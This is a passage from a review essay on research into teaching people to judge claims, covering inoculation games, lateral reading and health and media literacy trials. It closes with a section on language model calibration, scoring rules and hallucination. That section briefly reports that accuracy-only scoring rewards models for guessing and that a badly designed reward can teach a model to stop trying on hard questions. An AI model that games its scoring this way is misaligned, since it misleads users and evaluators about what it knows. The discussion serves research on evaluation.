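- The third covered five manipulation tactics, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonation. It used an approach called inoculation, in which people see weak examples of manipulation, with explanations, so that they can resist stronger ones later.

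After the video, each student used a phone to rate the scientific validity of three Instagram posts from 1 to 6. The researchers had made 16 posts from real news items. Half contained claims that fact-checkers had found false or misleading, and published research supported the other half. The control classes took the test before seeing any video.

None of the lessons improved accuracy overall. The estimated effects were close to zero, between −0.02 and 0.03 on the scale of the statistical model. Leaving out students who failed an attention check did not change the result.

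The lateral reading lesson seemed to help the few students who followed it. Those who said they had read laterally were more accurate, and more students did so after this lesson than in the control group. Martini and colleagues estimated the indirect gain in accuracy at 5.2%, but too few students changed their behaviour to produce a significant gain overall. Students chose whether to search, so those who did may have been more careful in other ways.

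The lesson on manipulation tactics made students more suspicious. It raised the odds of a more accurate rating by about 28% for false posts and lowered them by about 21% for true ones (coefficients of 0.250 and −0.239). The two effects almost cancelled out, so neither was visible in the overall result.

These students were too suspicious even without a lesson. The control group rejected the false posts 77% of the time but accepted the true ones only 32% of the time. With equal numbers of each, they would have judged about 55% of posts correctly, hardly better than the 50% they would have got by rejecting everything. Martini and colleagues deliberately chose sources that few students knew, which probably made them warier than usual. Even so, a lesson on how people manipulate the news was poorly suited to students who already doubted most of the accurate science they saw.

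The trial tested a short video, which is not the strongest way to teach lateral reading. The more successful trials gave students hours of lessons and practice, while these students mostly watched a presenter and then had to search on a phone. Their attention also varied widely, and 23% failed at least one attention check. The researchers found the increase in suspicion in an exploratory analysis and could no longer detect it one to four weeks later.

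### Do inoculation games improve discernment?

Most of the debate about inoculation has been over online games. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, the player uses six manipulation tactics to build a following as a fake news publisher. *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game, does much the same with false claims about COVID-19. People have played *Bad News* more than a million times, and the World Health Organization and the UK Cabinet Office have supported *Go Viral!*.

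The games' developers reported that players rated fake news as less reliable after playing. But the developers paid less attention to how players rated true news. One of their studies tested people on 18 false posts and only three true ones, and did not report the ratings of the true ones.

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) applied signal detection analysis to data from five papers on the two games. Compared with control groups, who had played Tetris or nothing, players improved at telling true news from false by only 0.08 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their response bias shifted by 0.41 standard deviations towards calling news false, whether or not it was.

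The original researchers reasonably argued that the games worked, because players' belief in fake news often fell more than their belief in true news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reply that greater caution alone can produce this pattern. For example, a trusting player might accept 95% of true posts and 50% of false ones. If the player then demands more evidence before believing anything, a standard signal detection model predicts that those rates could fall to about 80% and 21%.

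In this example, discernment has risen from 45 to 59 points, although the player is no better at telling which posts are more likely to be true. The player still makes fewer mistakes on an even mix of true and false posts, so extra caution can help people who start out too trusting, but it would hurt students like those in Italy.

The choice of test items can also make a game look more effective than it is. In the largest study, 13,564 people rated the same three false items and two true ones before and after playing *Bad News*, and became slightly better at telling true from false. But the true items were obviously reliable and the false ones were more ambiguous, so a general increase in suspicion would mostly have lowered the ratings of the false ones.

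Four teams of undergraduates at a Canadian university then tested *Bad News* independently, using 24 false posts and eight true ones. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 353 students. All four teams confirmed the original finding that the game reduces belief in false posts. Across the teams, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations, but belief in true posts also fell, by 0.51. The evidence was about eight to one in favour of the game not improving students' ability to tell true posts from false ones.

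### The developers' replies

The developers have responded partly by changing the games. For *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024), a team that included the creators of *Bad News* added a short exercise after the game. Players rated real and fake headlines and learned whether each rating was right and which manipulation tactic, if any, the headline used.

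In two laboratory experiments, with 191 and 321 people, players who got this feedback were better a week later at judging both real and fake news than those who had only played the game. In four further studies inside the games, feedback improved discernment mainly by making players more accurate about real news. These four studies are weaker evidence because they compared players from different periods instead of assigning them at random. But the result makes sense, because players who wrongly rejected a real headline found out that they had been too suspicious.

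The developers also dispute that inoculation mostly teaches suspicion. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without increasing response bias.

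This is a serious reply, because it covers many more people and uses the same general method as the critics. After reading it, Stafford became more inclined to think that inoculation works, but he points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all the experiments came from the same extended research group. If that group's fake items contained unrealistically clear signs of manipulation, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging ordinary news. More experiments of the same kind wouldn't fix that. Stafford stresses that he doesn't know whether the experiments have this flaw.

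Other analyses offer some favourable evidence. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20. General suspicion can't explain the rise for real information. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one kind of inoculation made people slightly better at recognising false claims that favoured delaying climate action, and they judged true claims about as well as before.

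Some forms of inoculation can probably improve discernment, but the case for playing *Bad News* without feedback is weak. The independent Canadian teams found that belief in true posts fell almost as much as belief in false ones, and the developers' feedback exercise helped mostly with judging real news. An outside team could settle more of the dispute by testing the newer versions on equal numbers of true and false items that are about equally hard to judge.

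### Warnings can have the same effect

Brief warnings and tips can also reduce trust in accurate information. In online experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, about 6,100 people saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones. The researchers tested the usual version of each message and one they had redesigned to avoid side effects.

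In the United States, five of the six messages reduced belief in the false claims, but four of the six also reduced belief in the true ones. Only the two kinds of fact-check improved discernment. In Poland, four messages reduced belief in the true claims and none improved discernment. The effects in Hong Kong were mostly too small to detect.

The redesigned media literacy tips were especially disappointing. They were meant to encourage more balanced criticism by teaching people to look for political bias instead of fake news. In both the United States and Poland, they made people more sceptical of true claims without significantly reducing belief in false ones.

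These messages were much shorter than a lesson. In the United States, the only country with a follow-up, all the effects had disappeared a week later. A single warning is therefore unlikely to make anyone permanently cynical. These experiments can't show whether years of repeated warnings might do so.

### Searching can make people too trusting

Telling students to look a story up instead of doubting it may not avoid these problems. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in five experiments that searching online made people more likely to believe false stories (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*). They asked Americans to judge popular news articles, most of them within two or three days of publication, and compared the answers with those of professional fact-checkers.

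The first and last experiments compared people who were encouraged or required to search with others who were not. In the middle three, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The last column here subtracts the effect on false stories from the effect on true ones:

| Experiment | Change in true stories rated true (points) | Change in false stories rated true (points) | Change in discernment (points) |
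|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +7.2 | +5.7 | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people, before and after | +2.1 | +7.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. Same articles, 3 to 6 months later | +4.7 | +6.6 | −1.9 |
| 4. COVID-19 articles | +3.0 | +6.7 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, required to use Google | +15.0 | +10.7 | +4.3 |

Searching mostly had the opposite effect to the lesson on manipulation tactics, since people accepted more true stories and more false ones. The increases for true stories in the second and fourth experiments were not statistically significant, so the exact changes in discernment are uncertain, but discernment did not consistently improve. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called a false article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed one changed their answer to false.

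Poor search results seem to explain much of the problem. In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded what Google returned. Searching increased belief in false stories among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. People were not randomly assigned to good or bad results, so other differences between the groups might also have contributed.

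What people typed strongly affected the results. Searches for a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable news site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches that used this phrase led to an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches that mentioned famine without the word "engineered" never did. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so searching for it led people back to sites that repeated the story.

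Participants were encouraged to search but were not taught lateral reading, so this does not mean that lateral reading lessons backfire. Students who learn only to "look it up" may paste the headline into a search engine, find three more sites with the same false story and take them for independent confirmation.

### Test true and false items together

A fair test of these lessons needs both true and false items that are about equally familiar and hard to judge. It also needs enough of each, since three true posts among 18 false ones are too few to show much about whether people have become too suspicious. Where possible, people should rate how likely each item is to be true, so that researchers can distinguish better judgement from a stricter or looser cut-off for calling something true. Developers of language models need the same kind of test, because a model can make fewer errors by refusing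 too many questions, without being any better at recognising what it doesn't know.

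## Which lessons lasted and spread beyond the test?

Some lessons in judging claims still had an effect a year later, and a few helped students with subjects they hadn't been taught. The gains were largest on tests that researchers had written around their own lessons. They were smaller when students faced an untaught concept or a real claim from daily life, and often too small to detect in students' behavior. Transfer from calibration training was similarly limited.

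### Health lessons in Ugandan primary schools

Informed Health Choices is a school programme that teaches children to judge claims about medical treatments. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention* (Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in 120 Ugandan schools. The researchers randomly assigned half of the schools to nine 80-minute lessons in one term, while the other half kept their usual teaching. In the lessons, children aged 10 to 12 read a comic-book story, did exercises and learned 12 concepts, including that personal stories are a poor guide to whether a treatment works and that a fair test compares similar groups of people.

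The children took a test of 24 multiple-choice questions, two for each concept, at the end of the term and again a year later. They needed 13 right answers to pass, and a child who guessed throughout would get about nine. The outcomes below run roughly from the closest to the lessons to the most distant:

| Outcome | Taught children | Control children |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test after a year | 80.1% | 51.5% |
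| Got both questions right on an untaught concept | 36.4% | 27.3% |
| Said they would find out what a claim was based on | 65.7% | 58.1% |
| Had thought about the basis of the last claim they heard | 53.7% | 48.8% |
| Average school exam mark, term after the lessons | 52.2% | 54.8% |

The pass rates make the difference look larger than it was. After a year, the taught children averaged about 16.5 correct answers and the control children about 12.7. The pass mark was so close to the control children's average that a gain of fewer than four questions took many children over it. That gain is still nearly one standard deviation, which is rare in education.

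The control children's pass rate also nearly doubled in a year without any lessons, from 26.8% at the end of the first term. Nsangi and colleagues considered several explanations, including practice from taking the test once before, and found none convincing. Of the taught children, 62% came back for the second test, compared with 45% of the control children. Under the worst assumption about the missing children, the average advantage of the lessons would fall from 16.7 percentage points to 6.4.

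The untaught concept was that someone can get better after a treatment without the treatment being the cause. The taught children led by about 9 points on it, roughly half their average lead on the taught concepts. This is near transfer, because the idea is closely related to the lesson on personal stories and the questions had the same format. But the children could not have gained this lead by memorising the textbook.

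The lessons had less effect on what children reported doing. After adjustment for differences between schools, children who took the lessons were 4.1 percentage points more likely to say they had thought about the basis of the last claim they heard. The plausible range was −1.2 to 9.6, so there may have been no effect.

Taught children also matched their trust in a claim to its basis more often, by 7.6 points. However, for four of the five possible bases, including a research study, the scoring accepted the answer that the child was "not very sure" because the reason was not good. A child who had learned to doubt everything would have scored well, so this measure can't distinguish better judgement from general scepticism.

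School exams were the outcome furthest from what the lessons taught. The researchers expected better marks in English, because of the extra reading, and in science. After adjustment, the two groups' average marks differed by only about one point, both in the term of the lessons and in the next. About a fifth of the schools did not supply results. The exams mostly tested other things, so the marks are weak evidence of whether children could judge health claims, but they show no sign that the lessons improved thinking in general.

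Other programmes have aimed at that kind of general improvement. In Philosophy for Children, pupils discuss open questions with their teacher and one another. Nsangi and colleagues cite a 2015 evaluation of it by Gorard, Siddiqui and See among British studies in which lessons in thinking raised academic attainment. But a later, larger English trial for the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, found no gain in its main outcome, reading among disadvantaged pupils. Neither result shows whether the pupils became better at judging claims, since a reading test doesn't measure that.

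### Teenagers in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda

The Informed Health Choices team then wrote a shorter course for secondary schools, with ten 40-minute lessons on nine concepts. They tested it in 244 schools with 11,344 students. Even straight after the lessons, 42% of the taught students did not pass the test, according to *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* (2023).

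Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year*, combined the follow-up results from all three countries:

| | Taught students who passed | Control students who passed | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the lessons | 58.1% | 25.7% | 33.3 points |
| One year later | 52.6% | 28.7% | 25.6 points |

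Chesire and colleagues put retention at 88%. They subtracted 10.8 points, for the 10.8% of students who would pass by guessing, from the taught students' earlier and later pass rates, then divided the later result by the earlier one: (52.6 − 10.8)/(58.1 − 10.8) = 0.88. This calculation leaves out the control students, who improved slightly. The taught students' lead over them fell from 33.3 points to 25.6, so about 77% of the lead remained.

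The taught students' lead over the others varied between countries. In Rwanda, *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports that 50.5% of taught students passed after a year, compared with 19.5% of the others. In Uganda, Ssenyonga, Oxman and colleagues (2025) report figures of 53% and 33% in *One-year follow-up effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention*.

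Teachers in Uganda often prepare students closely for exams, so teaching to the test was a real danger in these trials. The researchers kept the test from teachers and students until the end of the term, then collected every copy, including blank ones, so that nobody could practise for the follow-up. In Uganda, they stayed in touch with teachers through WhatsApp groups but posted no study materials in them, and research assistants supervised the test.

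These precautions make it unlikely that teachers drilled students on particular questions, as schools seem to have done in the American district that Koretz and colleagues studied. But the test was still not independent, because the same team designed the lessons, the test and the trials, and wrote two questions for each concept in the lessons. Control students had never studied these concepts, so they started at a disadvantage on every question.

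Nsangi and colleagues acknowledge that using their own test may have made the effects look larger. Gilbert and Soland's analysis found an average inflation of 0.14 standard deviations, which is too small to explain the whole gain in either the primary or the secondary trials. But the inflation could be larger when the test follows the lessons this closely, and nobody has given these students an independent test of the same skill.

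Children who took the primary course scored higher after a year than at the end of the term, while teenagers who took the secondary course scored lower. The primary course took about 12 hours, compared with about 7 for the secondary, and each primary pupil had an exercise book. Chesire and colleagues think the extra practice may explain the difference, but the courses also differed in the students' ages, the concepts and the materials.

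### Claims that students met in daily life

Students answering a multiple-choice question know there is a claim to judge and can see the possible answers, whereas in ordinary life people have to notice the claim themselves. Chesire and colleagues came closer to everyday conditions by asking ten randomly chosen students from each secondary school to describe a health claim they had come across in the past week. The students had to identify the recommended action, its supposed effect and the basis for the claim, then judge whether the claim was reliable.

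Among students who got the earlier steps right, 61.6% of the taught group judged the claim's reliability correctly, compared with 41.8% of the control group. The adjusted difference was 16.1 points, with a plausible range from 8.5 to 23.7. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, because students brought their own claims, which nobody could have prepared them for.

However, that comparison excludes most students because they failed at an earlier step. Of all the students who took part in this exercise, about 23% of the taught group and 12% of the control group got everything right. The lessons nearly doubled the success rate, but most taught students still could not do the whole task.

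Students thought they were using the lessons much more than this result suggests. In the questionnaire, 88% said they had used what they learned, either a little or a lot. These reports are weak evidence of skill, because a student might reasonably count arguing with a friend as using the lessons, even if they argued poorly.

Better judgement also did not clearly change how students made decisions. When explaining why they would or would not follow the advice in the claim, 42% of taught students mentioned its reliability, compared with 34% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Personal experience was by far the most common reason in both groups, although the lessons had warned against relying on it.

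The lessons may have spread some bad advice. Half of the teachers said they had seen students rely, at least sometimes, on the unreliable claims the lessons had used as examples. Some students may have remembered a claim but forgotten that it was an example of an unreliable one. Without comparable reports from the control schools, it is hard to know how much of this the lessons caused.

### From health to politics in Bihar

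The clearest case of lessons spreading to a new subject comes from Bihar, India's poorest state. For *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues randomly assigned 583 villages, with about 13,500 students aged 13 to 18, to either a media literacy course or lessons in conversational English. Both groups had classes, classmates and a teacher, so they differed mainly in what they studied.

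The course had four 90-minute sessions over about 14 weeks, with homework in between. A state government agency offered it as an official course with a certificate. Students learned how biases affect what people believe, how to check a source and when to hold back from sharing a story. In one role-play, a student practised talking to a parent who had repeated false health advice at dinner. The course used examples about health and avoided political claims.

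A few weeks after the last session, students rated the accuracy of eight health stories, half of them true. The taught students told true stories from false ones better than the English students did, by 0.32 standard deviations. Only two of the stories had come up in class, and the result held without them.

About four months after the course, the researchers telephoned 2,059 of the students and one parent or guardian of each. This time they added political stories that had spread during India's 2024 election. The table shows the effects in standard deviations:

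| Outcome after four months | Discernment | Rejecting false claims or bad sources | Accepting true claims or good sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, health stories | 0.26 | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| Students, political stories | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Parents, health stories | 0.27 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Students, trust in sources | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.07 |

Memory can't easily explain the political result, because the stories were new and the course had not covered politics. The result is far transfer in subject, but the task format was similar, since students again rated short statements for accuracy.

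All of these gains came from rejecting false claims and bad sources, so greater caution might explain part of them, even though none of the falls in the last column was statistically significant. The true health stories were very easy to judge (one was that smoking causes lung cancer), and almost everyone believed them. Students could have become much more suspicious and still accepted them. The same could be true of the true political stories if they were just as easy.

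Unlike the Italian students in the previous section, these students would probably still have benefited from more caution. Amar and colleagues found that the students tended to believe nearly everything they heard, and 55% of the control group thought exorcism could cure snake bites.

The taught students were no better than the English students at defining ideas from the course, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs. They seem to have learned to apply the lessons without remembering the terms. This looks more like what Perkins and Salomon call the low road to transfer, through habit, than the high road.

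Parents gained about as much as their children, which is surprising because the parents never attended a class. Students took home summary sheets and had homework that involved talking to their families. But the researchers could reliably detect the parents' gain only on health stories. Parents may mainly have learned particular facts, such as that cow urine does not cure COVID-19, while their children learned something more general.

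Overall, the course did not change the two choices the researchers used to measure behaviour. Students could enter a lottery for a newspaper subscription or an entertainment magazine, and could volunteer as a "truth ambassador" to help correct false claims in the community. Most students in both groups made the choices the researchers hoped for, which left little room for improvement. Boys who took the course became somewhat more willing to act against misinformation, but girls did not, perhaps because speaking up in public is harder for girls in Bihar.

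The trial's two groups had different kinds of teachers, so some of the effect may have come from better teachers. Those who taught media literacy included journalists, professors and fact-checkers, and the researchers recruited the English teachers separately.

### Why did a one-hour lesson fail?

In an earlier experiment in India, one of the same researchers gave people an hour of face-to-face media literacy training during the 2019 election (Badrinathan, 2021, *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*). Among the 1,224 participants, the training did not significantly improve the ability to identify misinformation. Supporters of the ruling party became worse at spotting false stories that suited their side.

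In Bihar, by contrast, Amar and colleagues found no sign that the course worked differently for supporters of different parties. They suggest that their course succeeded where shorter ones had failed because its sessions were repeated. Students who attended only one session showed no benefit, and most outcomes improved only among those who attended at least three.

This is a plausible explanation, but students chose how many sessions to attend, and the keener ones would probably have done better anyway. The two experiments also differed in ways other than length, any of which could have mattered. The one-hour lesson took place during an election and dealt with claims that people had political reasons to believe. The months-long Bihar course started with health and had the backing of a government agency that many parents trusted.

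### Choosing lateral reading and doing it

Students can also learn to recognise the right method without using it. Lodhi, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Wikipedia knowledge, algorithm awareness, and reading comprehension*, gave 483 undergraduates multiple-choice questions about the best way to check online content, and open tasks in which they had to evaluate content and explain what they did. Students often picked lateral reading in the multiple-choice questions but showed no sign of it in the open tasks.

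Preferring lateral reading doesn't seem to be enough for students to use it. Students who used it tended to read better, know more about Wikipedia and understand more about how algorithms select what people see online. Those who merely preferred it also tended to read better, but Lodhi and colleagues do not report the same general link with knowledge of Wikipedia or algorithms. These are correlations, so they can't show that teaching students about Wikipedia would make them check more sources. Lodhi and colleagues recommend giving students practice in acting on their preference.

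The choice of questions can therefore determine whether a lesson appears to have worked. *Measuring what matters* (Breakstone, McGrew and Smith, 2024) compared the results of two types of questions given to 109 ninth-grade students of one US biology teacher. The students had five hour-long lessons on lateral reading during the school year. Two of the questions were like those in the US school district trial described earlier. One was an open task about a climate change website with fossil fuel backing. The other was a multiple-choice question in which students chose between Wikipedia and a weak university page and picked the best reason.

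| Result | Before the lessons | After the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to read laterally in the open task | 7% | 61% |
| Chose the right source and reason in the multiple-choice question | 6% | 59% |

The similar figures do not show that the two types of questions are interchangeable, because the questions tested different skills on different websites and the students never did the same task in both formats. This multiple-choice question was also more demanding than one that asks which strategy is best, because students had to judge two real sources.

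Each format revealed something the other would not have. In the open task, some students would have passed as successful if researchers had only counted searches. They left the site and searched for its owner, but still reached the wrong conclusion because they took the organisation's funding from large companies such as Exxon Mobil as a sign that it was reliable.

On the multiple-choice question, the share of students who chose an answer dismissing Wikipedia as never useful fell from 40% before the lessons to 1% after. Another wrong answer said that Wikipedia has no control over its editors and that university pages are always reliable. After the lessons, 34% of students still chose it, down from 52%.

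The study had no control group, and the teacher had helped design the lessons, so other teachers might get smaller gains. *Wikipedia Hesitancy as an Obstacle to Civic Online Reasoning* describes a less successful course for 378 undergraduates. They had to decide whether a Wikipedia page or an opinion piece on an academic website was the better place to start research. The share who chose Wikipedia rose from 30.7% to only 42.1%, still below the 50% expected from guessing, so many students seem to have kept their old distrust of Wikipedia.

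### Better with an AI helper, no better alone

Students who do well with help may not have learned to do the task themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, using an AI chatbot that helped people judge news. The study, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 67 adults in the United States and Britain through three sessions over four weeks.

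In each session, participants first judged on their own whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with the chatbot, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items without help.

The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of the session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The fall came from fake items, which people increasingly took for real, while they judged real items about as well as before.

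People's own judgements also did not measurably improve after three sessions of detailed explanations. The accuracy of their first judgements in each session, made before they used the chatbot that day, was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, though this could easily be chance.

It is less clear that the chatbot made people worse. The study had no group doing the same tasks without it, so boredom or harder items in the later sessions could have caused the decline. People also seemed to recover between sessions, which fits tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on the chatbot better than a lasting loss of skill. Each person judged only a few items at a time, and 38 of the 105 people who started dropped out or failed attention checks.

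Participants were poor judges of what they had learned. Eighteen of them at first doubted that the chatbot was teaching them anything but later came to believe it was, although the group as a whole had not improved.

The way the chatbot taught may have mattered. In conversations about fake items, when the chatbot asked more guiding questions, people were slightly less accurate during the chat but more accurate afterwards, on their own. Perhaps the questions made people do more of the thinking themselves. However, the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so some links would appear by chance, and they did not randomly vary how often the chatbot asked questions.

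### What the successful programmes had in common

The randomised trials show that whole programmes can work. The Informed Health Choices lessons improved students' judgement of health claims for at least a year, and the Bihar course improved students' ability to tell true from false political stories, which it hadn't covered, for at least four months. Claims about which parts of the programmes produced these gains are mostly inference, because the researchers tested each programme as a whole.

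The most obvious feature the successful programmes share is repeated lessons. The African programmes had nine or ten, and the Bihar course had four long sessions with homework. The one-hour lesson in India, the short video in Italy and the brief training for German adults had weak or short-lived effects. This comparison across separate studies suggests that repetition helps, but longer programmes also tend to have better materials, more committed teachers and more official support, which may explain some of the difference.

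Practice has somewhat better support. Chesire and colleagues searched earlier reviews for teaching methods that help students retain what they learn. Of the 37 methods that seemed relevant to their lessons, they found evidence of better retention for only two: taking practice tests and drawing attention to the most important information. Other methods may work too, since most of the reviews had not reported retention. The evidence is also limited to remembering a lesson, and students who remember it may not apply it to a new subject.

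The successful programmes also taught a small number of general ideas and applied them to many examples. This probably helped students recognise the same problem in a new claim, and the results for the untaught concept in Uganda and the political stories in Bihar fit that explanation. But neither trial compared teaching general ideas with only correcting a list of false claims.

Trained teachers and class discussion probably also helped. Almost all the teachers in the African secondary schools found their training workshop useful, and the Bihar course relied heavily on role-play and group work. Chesire and colleagues found fairly convincing evidence that their lessons worked better in smaller classes, perhaps because students had more chance to take part. They did not randomly assign students to classes of different sizes, so small classes may have had other advantages.

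A trial that gave some classes two sessions and others four, with the same teachers and materials, could show how much repetition matters. Amar and colleagues wanted to vary the number of sessions in Bihar but did not have the budget. They estimate that the full course cost about $4.84 per student and could cost less than $1 if ordinary schoolteachers taught it with the existing materials.

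## Does changing how answers are scored make language models calibrated?

Rewarding a language model for accurate confidence during training makes it much better calibrated, at least on the kind of question it practises, usually with little loss of accuracy. A badly designed reward can instead teach a model to stop trying on hard questions. Most of the popular tests for comparing models still count only right answers, and several leading models guess on at least half of the questions they can't answer correctly.

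### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare language models to students who guess at hard exam questions. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. When the researchers asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots answered "I don't know".

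Some of these errors begin in pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur in millions of texts, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, the share of such facts a pretrained model gets wrong is at least about as large as the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if its training data were all accurate.

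Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but the usual scoring discourages that. Wrong answers lose no points and declining earns none, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests from prominent leaderboards, and only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers use scores like these to choose training data and methods, so they may unintentionally select for guessing.

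Two OpenAI models show how accuracy can mislead. The researchers gave both of them SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, first with no mention of the marking and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only right answers would count:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
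| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini also guessed, and its accuracy was slightly higher than o4-mini's.

Like the Dutch trainee radiologists who had a "don't know" option, GPT-5-mini rarely declined questions it could answer correctly. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100, adding about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones.

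### Telling the model how it will be marked

Students usually know before an exam whether wrong answers lose marks. In tests of language models, researchers have traditionally applied such penalties only when scoring the answers, so the model can't adjust to them. Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" tests, in which each question includes its marking scheme. The threshold rule is the same as in human exams, so if a wrong answer loses 3 marks, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

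If researchers state the penalty for mistakes, they can ask the same questions at several confidence thresholds and see whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. They can't test this with a hidden penalty, which favours whichever model already happens to guess at about the threshold the test's designer chose.

The researchers tried this in February 2026 with four of the leading models at the time. They wanted to know which kind of test would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it says "I don't know".

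The method works because invented answers tend to vary. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking a chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and getting three different wrong answers.

These are the average marks per question on SimpleQA, without and with the check:

| Model | Marking not stated, no penalty | Stated: no penalty | Stated: 1-mark penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
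| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. According to the same researchers' figures, the check also reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would show only the drop in accuracy. When the marking was stated, the check raised every score.

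The small gains in the middle column came from a different method. Declining can't raise the score when wrong answers carry no penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. Those gains therefore don't show that caution has no downside.

A hidden penalty would also have encouraged developers to use the check. With a 1-mark penalty that the question did not mention, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. An open rubric also lets models respond to the penalty. Without the check, stating the penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

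The models still didn't become cautious enough. They nearly always declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. But without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 marks, which is worse than if they had replied "I don't know" to every question.

The experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows which methods tests with open rubrics would reward, but they did not train any models on those rubrics. That developers would change their models in response to such tests is a prediction, though a reasonable one given how much attention leaderboards get.

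### Is a stated penalty realistic?

People who use a chatbot rarely say how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use. Such tests could also measure whether a model can work out, without being told, that getting an elevator's load limit wrong is worse than getting an acronym wrong. But they reply that researchers would first have to agree on how serious each mistake is, and that stating the penalty avoids this problem.

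This doesn't fully answer the objection. A model might learn to obey a stated threshold but still guess when none is stated, much as a student who is careful in exams can be careless in conversation. GPT-5's low score under the hidden penalty suggests this could happen. Developers would probably need both tests that state the threshold and tests that don't.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem won't disappear as models learn more or search the web, because some questions will always be unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. They also think that tests designed to catch hallucinations won't solve it, because a model that improves on one of them can lose marks on many tests that are more widely used.

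They also argue against relying on calibration error. A model could answer every question falsely, state 0% confidence each time and be perfectly calibrated, while misleading any user who ignored the number. This is a good reason not to evaluate or train a model on calibration alone.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can change the reward they use in reinforcement learning without waiting for better public tests. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give an answer and then state its confidence, *f*, as a number from 0 to 1. The reward is 2*f* − *f*² for a right answer and −*f*² for a wrong one.

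This is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty. For a right answer, 1 − (*f* − 1)² = 2*f* − *f*², and for a wrong one, 0 − (*f* − 0)² = −*f*². If the model's real chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is:

*p*(2*f* − *f*²) − (1 − *p*)*f*² = 2*pf* − *f*² = *p*² − (*f* − *p*)²

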